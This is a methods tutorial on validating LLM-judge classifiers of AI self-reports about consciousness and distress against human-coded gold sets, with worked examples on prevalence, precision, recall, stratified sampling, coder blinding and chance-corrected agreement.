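# Validating language-model classifiers of AI self-reports against human-coded gold sets

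## What the classifier does and why it has to be checked against people

An AI self-report is a statement that an AI system makes about its own states, preferences, experience or behaviour. Researchers collect self-reports by repeatedly asking language models the same questions, which often produces more free-text answers than a small team can read. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gathered 4,000 responses from each of nine models to measure expressions of distress, and *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measures denials of consciousness in 115 models. Researchers therefore usually use another language model, the classifier (many papers call it an LLM judge), to read the answers. The classifier receives one answer at a time, with instructions, and returns a code such as affirmation, denial or hedge.

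The percentages in the paper are calculated by counting the classifier's codes. If the classifier misreads a certain kind of answer, the percentages will include that error, and readers can't detect it from the percentages alone. Researchers usually check for such errors by comparing the classifier's codes with a gold set, a sample of the same answers coded by people.

### One question, three answers

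In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) asked eight models "Are you conscious?" through their ordinary consumer interfaces in March and April 2026. GPT-5.2 replied "No, I'm not conscious", which is a denial. Claude Opus 4.6 replied "I don't know" and rejected both a confident yes and a confident no, which is a hedge. Five of the eight models denied being conscious, three hedged and none affirmed it. Affirmations are easier to get in experiments that try to elicit them. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), a model whose internal processing the researchers had altered answered a longer version of the question with "Yes. I am."

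A list of keywords is enough to sort answers that short, and *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) prints one. Its rubric searches each answer for hedging phrases first ("maybe", "uncertain", "I'm not sure"), then for denials ("no", "I don't"), then for assertions ("yes", "I feel"), then for deflections, and files the rest under "other". It easily misclassifies longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told Comșa that it did not know, that it might have "some dim functional analog to experience", and that it might equally have no inner life at all. A human reader would call that a hedge. The rubric classifies it as a denial because the answer contains none of the listed hedging phrases and "I don't know" contains "I don't". It would also classify "I feel nothing" as an assertion because that answer contains "I feel".

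A language model can do better because it takes in the whole answer. Its instructions, the classifier prompt, name the question, define the codes and fix the form of the output. For the question above, a prompt might run:

> Below is an answer that an AI system gave to the question "Are you conscious?" Assign one code. AFFIRM: the answer claims consciousness. DENY: the answer denies consciousness. HEDGE: the answer does neither, or qualifies its claim so heavily that it could be read either way. Code the claim as written, whether or not you find it plausible. Quote the words you based the code on.

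Real prompts are longer, mainly because they specify what not to count. To measure distress, Soligo and colleagues told the classifier to quote the single most negative passage in a response and rate it from 0 to 10, and gave sample phrases for each band. They also told it not to count a model's repeated attempts at a task as negative emotion, presumably because a classifier had made that mistake.

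To create a gold set, people label responses using the same instructions as the classifier. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, three annotators independently labelled 997 responses with the rubric that the two judge models had used, and the majority label served as the reference. GPT-5.5 matched the majority label in 90.8 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 91.5 percent of the 973 cases for which it returned a usable judgment.

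A gold set records how particular people read particular texts, and other people may read them differently. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge model with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The model's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with those of three experts, but between 0.03 and 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' ratings were reliable as a group, not random, so the crowdworkers were apparently rating something different from the experts. A claim that a classifier "agrees with humans" therefore means little unless the paper says who those humans were.

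### Reading a statement and believing it

A coder who labels "Yes. I am." as an affirmation of consciousness has coded it correctly whether or not the model is conscious. Researchers and readers can easily mistake accurate coding of a self-report for evidence that the self-report is true, and a high agreement figure makes that mistake easier to make.

*Consciousness Cluster* illustrates the difference between classifying what a model says about itself and judging whether it is true. GPT-4.1 ordinarily denies being conscious, but after fine-tuning on 600 short examples, it says it is conscious. A perfect classifier would code the original model's answers as denials and the fine-tuned model's as affirmations, regardless of whether either claim is true. The paper takes no position on that question, and human coding would not help answer it.

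Comșa gives two reasons for distrusting the content of such answers. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of first-person reports, so they can produce convincing ones without having anything to report. In the later stages of training, developers also steer what a model says about its own consciousness, which may well explain why most of the eight answers sound so alike. Both are reasons not to treat a validated count of affirmations as evidence of experience, though self-reports can still be studied as behaviour.

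Testing whether an answer is sincere requires a different tool. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked models from three families more than a hundred questions about consciousness and subjective experience, then trained detectors on the models' internal activations to look for beliefs that the answers might conceal. The models consistently denied being sentient, and the detectors found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. These results concern what a model functionally believes about itself and leave open whether that belief is correct.

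### A worked example with 2,000 answers

Suppose researchers have collected 2,000 answers to "Are you conscious?" and want to count the affirmations. Denials and hedges both count as "not an affirmation". Suppose also, unrealistically, that people have coded all 2,000 answers, so every answer has a human label to compare with the classifier's. The numbers are invented but not extreme.

| | People: affirmation | People: not an affirmation | Total |
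|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: affirmation** | 80 | 95 | 175 |
| **Classifier: not an affirmation** | 20 | 1,805 | 1,825 |
| **Total** | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

People found 100 affirmations, so the prevalence, the true share of answers in the category, is 100/2,000, or 5 percent. ("True" here means true according to the gold set.) Two measures take the human codes as their starting point and run down the columns:

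- Recall is the share of human-coded affirmations that the classifier also flags: 80/100 = 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of human-coded non-affirmations that the classifier also leaves alone: 1,805/1,900 = 0.95.

Precision, computed from the top row, is the share of the classifier's affirmations that people also coded as affirmations. Here it is 80/175 = 0.46, so people coded more than half of those answers as something else.

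These errors inflate the headline figure. The classifier labels 175 of 2,000 answers as affirmations, or 8.75 percent, while human coders find 100, or 5 percent. It misses 20 percent of the 100 affirmations and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the 1,900 other answers, but because there are so many more of those, it makes 95 false alarms and only 20 misses.

Nor would a simple agreement rate raise the alarm. The classifier and the human coders agree on 1,885 of the 2,000 answers, which is 94.25 percent. A program that stamped "not an affirmation" on every answer without reading it would agree on 95 percent. (Kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement chance would produce, exists for this reason.)

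Precision depends on prevalence in a way that recall and specificity, by their definitions, do not. Write p for the prevalence. The classifier's reported rate is then

reported rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

and precision is the first of those two terms divided by the whole. In the example, the first term is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, the second is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, the sum is 0.0875, and 0.04/0.0875 gives 0.46 again. If recall stays at 0.80 and specificity at 0.95 while the prevalence changes, the same classifier performs like this:

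| True prevalence | Rate the classifier reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 8.75% | 0.46 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 0.94 |

When 20 percent of answers are affirmations, false alarms and misses cancel out and the reported rate is exactly right, although one in five flagged answers is still wrongly flagged. For a model that never affirmed consciousness, the classifier would report a rate of 5 percent, all of it false alarms. A classifier that looks decent therefore distorts the results most when a code is rare, and affirmations of consciousness are rare in the ordinary answers of many current models.

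None of these figures can be calculated without the columns of human codes. Researchers who want to avoid the cost of human coding tend to offer one of two cheaper checks.

### Running the classifier again

The first is to run the classifier several times on the same answers and see whether the codes change, which they sometimes do. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judge models three times each with identical prompts and settings, and measured each judge's agreement with itself on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. On the yes-or-no question of whether a summary is consistent with its source article, Llama 3.1 scored 0.33, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63 and Qwen 3 scored 0.79. On the harder task of picking the better of two chatbot conversations, Qwen 3 was again the steadiest, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3 percent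 of cases.

A classifier can fail this consistency check, and one that fails badly has a serious problem whatever people would say about its codes. Passing, however, does not show that its codes match people's. Haldar and Hockenmaier also switched off the random sampling that makes a model's output vary, which forces the same verdict every time. Accuracy against the human labels dropped slightly for all three judges (Qwen 3 went from an average of 79.4 to 79.2 percent), by amounts small enough to be noise. Taking the majority verdict of three varying runs helped a little, raising Qwen 3 to 80.6 percent.

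Later studies found judges that were far more consistent but still inaccurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. One repeated its exact score in 97.3 percent of cases and the other in 92.3 percent. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were 0.275 and 0.340, and both scored too high, the first by 23 points on average. The human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, so a vague task does not explain the models' errors.

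Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found two that had self-agreement scores above 0.95 but strongly favoured the response in a particular position. One, Qwen 3 8B, was 19 percentage points away from an even split between the positions. They point out that a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly consistent.

The gap can be even larger when the task is to mark passages rather than choose a label. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-generated stories, a judge's markings of Hausa texts matched its own earlier markings with an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 0.82, but matched human markings with a score of 0.08 under strict matching.

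In the worked example, the 95 false alarms might all be answers like "I notice something that functions like curiosity", which the classifier labels as claims of consciousness but the human coders do not. A classifier with this systematic error will flag the same 95 answers on every run.

### Asking a second language model

The other substitute is to have a different model code the same answers. A second model often shares the first one's tendencies, so this check can be weaker than it looks.

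Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where a trusted label identified the better one. Each judge was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Two judges that are each wrong on 8 percent of items would both be wrong on 0.64 percent if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, comparing the two judges would not reveal about 60 percent of either one's errors, because the other judge would make the same mistake and the two would agree.

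In that study, frontier judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from one provider did. Pairing a frontier model with a small open-weight one lowered the error correlation to 0.07, but the small models were also much less accurate. Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-model panel is worth a little over two independent votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges contradicted the human label on 38 items of one dataset, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of those items may be hard enough to trip up unrelated judges too, but whatever the cause, someone relying on the panel would have received a unanimous vote that contradicted the human label.

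An older study is closer to coding free text. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) asked models and people whether the parts of a survey summary fitted together. Two of the models, Claude 2.1 and Titan Express, gave the same rating 91 percent of the time and matched the human ratings 79 and 78 percent of the time, respectively. Models sometimes reported complete alignment where people saw a partial mismatch.

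The distress study by Soligo and colleagues used this second kind of check. They gave models impossible number puzzles and other questions, rejected every answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. To validate the ratings, they had GPT-5-mini score 260 randomly chosen responses with the same prompt. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.79, and 78 percent of GPT-5-mini's scores fell within one point of Claude's. The paper reports no human ratings.

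Those figures are respectable but leave much unresolved. Most of the models tested rarely showed any distress, so a random sample of 260 responses probably contained many calm ones, on which two judges could hardly differ by more than a point. The main results count responses scoring 5 or higher, so judges who gave a 4 and a 5 would be within one point of each other but disagree on whether the response counts. Both judges also used the same prompt, so a flaw in its wording would have affected both.

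The paper's appendix, which prints extracts from each model's highest-scoring responses, shows signs that the classifier misread some of them. One extract from Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated 6, is plain arithmetic with the word "FORBIDDEN!" beside a number that the puzzle had ruled out. A nearly identical line in the main text is rated 2. An extract from OLMo, rated 5, is about font settings on Android phones and includes the phrase "unbearable text mode". The extracts are short, and the text around them may be more emotional, but a human reader would at least have checked that text.

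The central finding is reliable enough. Over 70 percent of the eight-turn conversations with the largest Gemma model reached a score of 5, against under 1 percent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families, and misreading arithmetic would not produce a gap that large. The small percentages are less reliable. After retraining, Gemma's rate of high-frustration responses fell from 35 to 0.3 percent, a rate so low that a few false positives could make up most of the count and a few missed cases could double it. Human scores for the same 260 responses, plus some extra ones from either side of the cut-off, would have shown how often people agree with the classifier when it gives a 5.

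## Building the human-coded reference sample

Suppose the researchers in the worked example can pay for human codes on a few hundred of their 2,000 answers. Which answers they choose determines whether the gold set can reveal affirmations the classifier missed, and what the coders know while reading determines whether their labels are independent of the classifier's. Most of these choices are hard to undo once coding begins.

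### Start from the claim

To report that a model affirms consciousness in 9 percent of its answers, a paper needs a gold set that shows how often the classifier flags a non-affirmation and how often it misses a real one. Claiming that one model affirms more often than another requires those error rates for both models, which takes roughly twice as many human labels. A single accuracy figure pooled over all codes and models doesn't support either claim very well.

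Human coders should assign the same label that the study's percentages are based on. In the distress study by Soligo and colleagues, that label is whether a response scored 5 or higher, not the exact score. Some pipelines use one prompt to extract the key sentence from an answer and another to code it. For these pipelines, people should code the whole answer, because they can't notice a badly chosen sentence if it is the only one they see.

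### Give the coders what the classifier receives

Coders need the same text and the same written definitions, usually called a codebook, as the classifier. They can't code an answer such as "Yes, in a way" without seeing the question, and if they can read the answering model's private reasoning, they may code something that never appeared in the answer.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, had a judge model and a human coder sort 521 suspect details in machine-written references into partly correct, taken from another source, or invented. The two disagreed on 37 of the 39 items about publication type because they followed different rules. The coder counted a related type as partly correct, while the judge counted every mismatch as invented. Stating the rule in the codebook might have reduced that disagreement, but coding more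 items would not have. The same could happen with self-reports if the coders had agreed among themselves that "functional emotions" count as emotions and nobody had added this to the classifier prompt.

Coders should not know which model or experimental condition produced an answer, since someone who expects Claude to hedge is likely to find hedges. Rao and Callison-Burch shuffled and renumbered their items so that coders could not infer anything from the order. Shuffling and renumbering are not enough for self-reports, because an answer may name its developer, as in "As an AI developed by OpenAI". Researchers can mask such names, but then the classifier should also code the masked version of the gold set, so that it and the coders read the same text. If masking changes the classifier's codes, that is a problem worth reporting.

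### What a simple random sample can measure

The simplest design draws answers at random from the whole collection. Researchers can then calculate precision, recall and specificity without adjustment, as in the worked example. But a random sample will contain few examples of a rare code. At 5 percent prevalence, 1,000 random answers will contain about 50 affirmations, give or take 13.

Recall depends on those 50 answers alone. Its 95 percent margin of error is approximately

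margin = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of human-coded affirmations)

If people code 1,000 answers and find 50 affirmations, an estimated recall of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the true recall could plausibly lie anywhere from 69 to 91 percent. The same sample contains about 950 non-affirmations, so an estimated specificity of 95 percent has a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

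| Human-coded affirmations | Random answers needed at 5% prevalence | Margin around a recall of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | ±16 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | ±11 points |
| 100 | 2,000 | ±8 points |
| 200 | 4,000 | ±6 points |

At 1 percent prevalence, 50 affirmations would take about 5,000 answers.

The formula assumes that the collection is much larger than the sample and that the answers are independent, but self-reports often aren't independent. If one model supplied 40 of the 50 affirmations in nearly identical words, the classifier will probably get all 40 right or all 40 wrong, so the real uncertainty is far larger than 11 points. Spreading the sample across models and question wordings helps.

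### Coding only the flagged answers

Coding only the answers that the classifier flagged should find most of the affirmations, but it cannot measure recall. In the worked example, coders would review 175 flagged answers and confirm 80 as affirmations. This gives a precision of 46 percent, but the coders would never see the 20 affirmations that the classifier missed. Recall would come out at 80/80, or 100 percent, however many the classifier missed.

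Medical researchers call this verification bias. When doctors perform the definitive test only on patients with abnormal scans, they overestimate the scan's sensitivity (the medical term for recall), as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. The bias is milder when doctors also test some of the other patients, but too few. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 are found to have the disease. Among biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, or 91 percent. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have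 the disease, so the scan detects only 57 percent of all cases.

Researchers can make the same correction for a classifier if they also code a random sample of the unflagged answers. Suppose they code 200 of the 1,825. Each coded answer then represents about nine unflagged answers (1,825/200), so each missed affirmation they find counts as about nine.

| Misses found in 200 unflagged answers | Estimated misses in all 1,825 | Estimated recall |
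|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 18 | 81% |
| 3 | 27 | 75% |
| 5 | 46 | 64% |

The collection contains 20 misses, so the coders should find about two. By chance, they would find none in about one draw in ten, and five or more in about one in seventeen. The same classifier could therefore appear perfect or mediocre, depending on the draw.

Finding no misses is the most misleading result. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) discusses this problem for searches of large document collections, such as those that lawyers carry out before a trial. People who evaluate their own search and report only the estimate have a perverse incentive to check fewer documents, because a smaller sample is less likely to contain a miss. As a rule of thumb, when a random sample of n answers contains no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 200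 answers that is 1.5 percent, or 27 misses among the 1,825, so finding none supports a recall of at least about 75 percent.

Webber also shows that the usual margin of error works badly when misses are rare, and that the recall estimate itself can be too high. In one scenario with a true recall of 25 percent and 100 documents checked on each side, the estimates averaged 31 percent. He recommends a simulation that draws plausible values for the number of misses among the uncoded answers from a distribution fitted to the sample (a beta-binomial with both prior parameters set to 0.5), computes recall for each draw and reports the middle 95 percent of the results. If the coders found two misses in the 200 unflagged answers, the recall estimate would be 81 percent, with an interval from roughly 60 to 95 percent. A paper that gave only the estimate would leave out this uncertainty.

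### Stratifying by verdict and by hedging

Researchers can narrow that interval without coding more answers if they have some idea where the misses are, and the classifier's own codes are a good place to start. Suppose the classifier coded 225 of the 1,825 unflagged answers as hedges and 1,600 as denials, and 18 of the 20 missed affirmations are among the hedges. We would expect most of them there, because "I think there is something it is like to be me, though I can't prove it" is easier to mistake for a hedge than for a flat denial. The researchers could then code all 175 flagged answers, plus a random 100 of those the classifier coded as hedges and a random 100 of those it coded as denials.

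This is a stratified sample, and its totals need sampling weights. The weight of an answer is the size of its group divided by the number of answers coded from that group. With typical luck, the result would look like this:

| Classifier's code | Answers | Coded by people | Weight | Affirmations found | Estimated affirmations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFFIRM | 175 | 175 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| HEDGE | 225 | 100 | 2.25 | 8 | 18 |
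| DENY | 1,600 | 100 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 375 | | 88 | 98 |

The estimated recall is 80/98, or 82 percent, and the estimated prevalence is 98/2,000, or 4.9 percent. Without the weights, recall would be 80/88, or 91 percent, and prevalence would be 23 percent. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test set for detecting money laundering, uses the same weighting. It keeps every illicit transaction, samples the legitimate ones, and weights each transaction by the inverse of its chance of selection before computing precision.

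The variable that defines the groups does not have to be accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups model outputs by the model's reported confidence, which may be badly calibrated. The paper points out that the estimate is still valid because the researchers sample at random within each group and weight the results. Grouping by a crude list of hedging words would also give a valid estimate, though researchers have to label more outputs to reach the same precision when the grouping is poor.

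With 375 human codes to spend on the worked example, the choice of design makes a considerable difference. The margins below are approximate.

| Design | Margin on precision | Margin on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 375 answers at random from all 2,000 | ±15 points | ±16 points |
| All 175 flagged, plus 200 random unflagged | none | ±20 points |
| All 175 flagged, plus 100 hedges and 100 denials | none | ±11 points |

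A common compromise is to code every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest, but this estimates recall less well than simple random sampling. A simple random sample of 375 would include about 342 unflagged answers, which are the only ones the classifier can have missed. The advantage over simple random sampling comes from splitting the unflagged answers by hedging.

Other studies have found similar gains. An appendix to *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, simulates checks on a model that detects topics in interview notes. Taking 60 items from each of ten bands of the model's predicted probability cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human reviews each group needs, assigning fewer to groups where the model predicts human ratings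 well. This saves the most reviews when such groups make up most of the collection, as flat denials of consciousness often do.

Large weights can let a single answer change an estimate substantially. In the example, there is about one chance in eight that the 100 coded denials include a missed affirmation. That one answer would count as 16 and lower the estimated recall from 82 to 70 percent. Researchers should look closely at any result that depends on one or two heavily weighted answers. The obvious remedy is to code more answers from the group those answers came from.

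Stratifying by model and by condition ensures that the gold set covers everything the paper compares. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people rate 300 of 2,500 AI answers, stratified by model family, by the trait that the question targeted, and by whether the judge models' score fell in the bottom, middle or top third. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) set quotas by setting, method and the judge's verdict. But every added variable multiplies the number of groups, so a sample of a few hundred answers soon has few in each group. Fifteen answers from each of 20 models can show that the classifier doesn't fail badly on any of them, but they are too few to give a reliable error rate for any one model.

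### Keep tuning and testing apart

Researchers usually refine a classifier prompt over several rounds, comparing the classifier's codes with human ones and adding instructions to correct misreadings. This fits the prompt to the quirks of those particular answers, so agreement on them overstates how well the classifier will do on the rest. Researchers therefore need one set of human-coded answers for tuning and another for testing, which they leave untouched until the prompt is final. If they change the prompt after seeing the test results, they need a new test set, because they have now used the old one for tuning.

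Self-reports should be split by question, so that all answers to a question go into either the development set or the test set. Ten answers by one model to the same question may be nearly identical, and if five go into each set, the test set contains little that the prompt's author has not already seen.

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) presents 60 models with users who insist, beg or flatter, and records whether each model holds its position and in what manner. Parikh wrote the codebook from 40 transcripts, had six language models apply it to the whole collection, revised it once based on their disagreements and then froze it. Three people tested it on 50 transcripts that had supplied none of its examples. Parikh also tried a further revision but dropped it because it made the language models agree more with one another but no more with any of the people. Without unassisted human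 codes for comparison, the higher agreement among the models would have looked like an improvement in the codebook.

Codebooks also need tuning, and the rules researchers add can shift the counts. For *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), three coders practised on 30 separate interactions in which a user had challenged a model. Their agreement on why the model changed or kept its answer fell short of a threshold set in advance. The researchers then required a quotation for every "principled" code, told coders to choose "capitulation" when the basis was ambiguous, and added a code for borderline cases. Agreement then passed the threshold. But a default for ambiguous cases produces some of the agreement simply by telling coders what to choose, and it increases the count of the default code. The paper describes its capitulation figures as a lower bound, although this rule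 would push them up. A codebook for self-reports that assigned every unclear answer to "denial" would increase the count of denials in the same way.

### Who should code, and how many people

One coder is too few, as *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) demonstrates. Four people searched the same 151 items for straw men, positions that a writer attributes to nobody in particular in order to reject them. They found 42, 7, 40 and 12. A gold set coded by one of them could have put the prevalence as high as 28 percent or as low as 5, and the same classifier could have seemed to flag too few items or too many. Deciding whether a hedged answer amounts to a claim of experience is probably a similar judgment.

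Two independent coders are enough to expose such a problem. A third allows majority votes, though with three codes to choose from, all three coders can still disagree. When money is short, the second coder can code just a random subset of the sample.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, did this, and their validation is a useful model for self-report studies. In each of their conversations a user asks a question, the model answers, a scripted user objects ("That's completely false"), and the model replies. They ran 14 models through 2,310 such scenarios and had Llama 3.3 70B code the 32,340 final replies on four dimensions:

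- claim outcome: whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim;
- authority: whether it kept the right to judge, passed it to an outside expert or source, or yielded to the user;
- social strategy: whether it validated the user, stayed neutral or pushed back;
- evidence: what support it offered.

The classifier also flagged explicit apologies. An expert coded 320 replies using the codebook on which the classifier's prompts were based. The sample covered all models, task types, subjects, and kinds and strengths of challenge. A second expert coded 100 of these replies without seeing the first expert's or the classifier's labels. Kappa in the table is agreement corrected for chance.

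| | Classifier and first expert (320 replies) | Kappa | Two experts (100 replies) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim outcome | 70.9% | 0.52 | 69.0% | 0.54 |
| Authority | 91.2% | 0.78 | 82.0% | 0.56 |
| Social strategy | 86.9% | 0.72 | 89.0% | 0.69 |
| Evidence | 79.7% | 0.67 | 70.0% | 0.52 |
| Average of the four | 82.2% | 0.67 | 77.5% | 0.58 |
| Explicit apology | 97.2% | 0.94 | 97.0% | 0.91 |

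On claim outcome, the classifier agreed with the expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Alnasser and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty lies in the distinction itself, which people also find hard. That explanation fits poorly with the results for the 69 of 100 replies to which both experts gave the same claim-outcome code. These should have been the easy cases, but the classifier matched the experts on only 44.9 percent of them. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the match rose to 85.2 percent. So the classifier seems to draw the line between keeping a claim and softening it in a different place from both experts. With only one expert, the researchers could not have distinguished this from ordinary human disagreement.

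The sample holds only about 23 replies per model, so an agreement rate of 82 percent for any single model would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The paper's comparisons between models therefore rest on the assumption that the classifier errs similarly on all of them. The sample was also not stratified by the classifier's verdict. The classifier coded 1.5 percent of all replies as "replaced", so a sample of 320 would contain about five of them.

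Researchers who code their own data know the codebook best, but they also know which result they are hoping for. Parikh coded alongside two students, who had each spent about 45 minutes on a worked example. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* used coders from outside the research team who had experience coding text and had not seen the paper's claims. This seems the better arrangement when there is money for it. Contreras hired 151 people online, gave each of them two practice items with feedback, and collected 906 ratings. The raters agreed only modestly on individual answers, but Contreras needed averages for whole models, and each average drew on about 37 ratings. A gold set for a classifier has to be right about individual answers, so a crowd trained on two practice items is a riskier choice there.

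Untrained coders may also merge codes that the researchers want to keep separate. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, the five raters treated refusing a request and not flattering the user as almost the same thing, while the judge model scored them as nearly unrelated. The paper doesn't settle whether the raters or the judge had it right, and it probably couldn't have, because it had only 73 responses and its panel was not independent.

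### Do not show coders the classifier's label

Having annotators check suggested labels is a bad way to build a gold set, even if it looks faster than having them choose labels from scratch. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the practice with 410 paid online annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. Five people tagged each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines, with or without suggestions from GPT-4. The majority's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 percent without suggestions and by 81 to 87 percent with them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the increase.

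The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's tags were the same in both comparisons. The suggestions would also have changed an analyst's conclusions about the community. People working alone found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people with suggestions found 19. Annotators with GPT-4's help were also slower, taking 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for unaided annotators, though they had an extra question to answer.

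Agreement among the coders doesn't reveal this, because it rises as well. When the interface highlighted the suggested tags in advance, all five annotators agreed in 38 percent of cases, up from 8 percent.

These were online workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might be less easily swayed. But the problem also affects tasks with a single correct answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emission figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong figures, presumably because accepting was less work. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonus payments had no consistent effect. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports the one contrary result, that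 suggested labels hardly changed the variety of descriptions people gave to ambiguous videos. That pilot had 18 annotators and 30 videos, and the paper calls it too small to rule out subtler shifts.

A model's labels can still be useful after annotators have recorded their own. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about what speakers reveal about themselves, annotators saw the model's output only after recording a first judgment. An expert then reviewed the disagreements and found cases that the annotators had overlooked. This procedure makes sense for a rare code, since someone who has read 300 denials in a row may well miss an affirmation that follows.

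### Keep every label

When coders disagree, someone usually decides on a final label, a step called adjudication. The adjudicated label is a convenient reference for the classifier, but it should not replace the coders' independent labels.

The three people who coded Parikh's 50 transcripts had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.46. Parikh then reviewed their disagreements with the language models under one set of written rules, accepting 113 additional marks and ruling out 73. Agreement among the three sets of human labels rose to 0.79, but Parikh says this higher figure largely measures the consistency of one person's rulings. All but one of the 113 accepted marks had already been proposed by at least three of the six language models. The adjudicated labels then matched the models' majority at 0.83, which Parikh calls "partly circular".

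The adjudication may still have improved the labels. Parikh revised his labels before one of the other coders began, and that coder never saw the models' marks. On the two codes that the revision changed most, Parikh's agreement with that coder rose from 0.33 to 0.83 and from 0.26 to 0.80. He had evidently missed things at first that the other coder also noticed. He could make this comparison only because he had kept both versions of his labels.

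The reference sample should have one row for each coder and answer, containing the label before discussion, any label after discussion, and the sampling weight. Agreement between coders should be calculated from the labels before discussion, and at least one comparison with the classifier should use them too. Complete records also let others recheck the headline number. *The Granularity Gap* first reported an agreement of 0.71 among its raters but later withdrew that figure as unreproducible. The revised paper reports 0.31 for the responses that all five raters had coded.

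## Measuring agreement beyond chance

Recording every coder's labels lets researchers calculate how often the coders agreed with one another and with the classifier. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers to which two coders gave the same code. In the worked example it is 0.94, slightly lower than for a program that assigns codes without reading the answers. A University of York teaching page, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, describes two observers who agree on 68 percent of subjects although their ratings are statistically unrelated.

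Chance-corrected coefficients subtract the agreement that such coders would reach anyway. Most of them share one formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for anything worse. The coefficients differ in how they define chance, and in the worked example that difference alone moves the result from 0.55 to 0.93.

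### Two coders: Cohen's kappa

Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced kappa for two coders and unordered codes. Its chance term imagines that both coders assign codes at random, independently of each other, while each keeps using every code as often as before:

chance agreement = sum over codes of (first coder's rate for the code × second coder's rate for the code)

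The classifier codes 8.75 percent of answers as affirmations and people code 5 percent. At those rates, random coders would both say "affirmation" for 0.0875 × 0.05 = 0.4 percent of answers and both say "not an affirmation" for 0.9125 × 0.95 = 86.7 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.871, and

kappa = (0.9425 − 0.871) / (1 − 0.871) = 0.55

Chance accounts for 87 of the 100 possible points of agreement, and the classifier gained about seven of the remaining 13. The program that labels everything "not an affirmation" has raw and chance agreement of 0.95 each, so its kappa is 0.

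### More coders and missing labels

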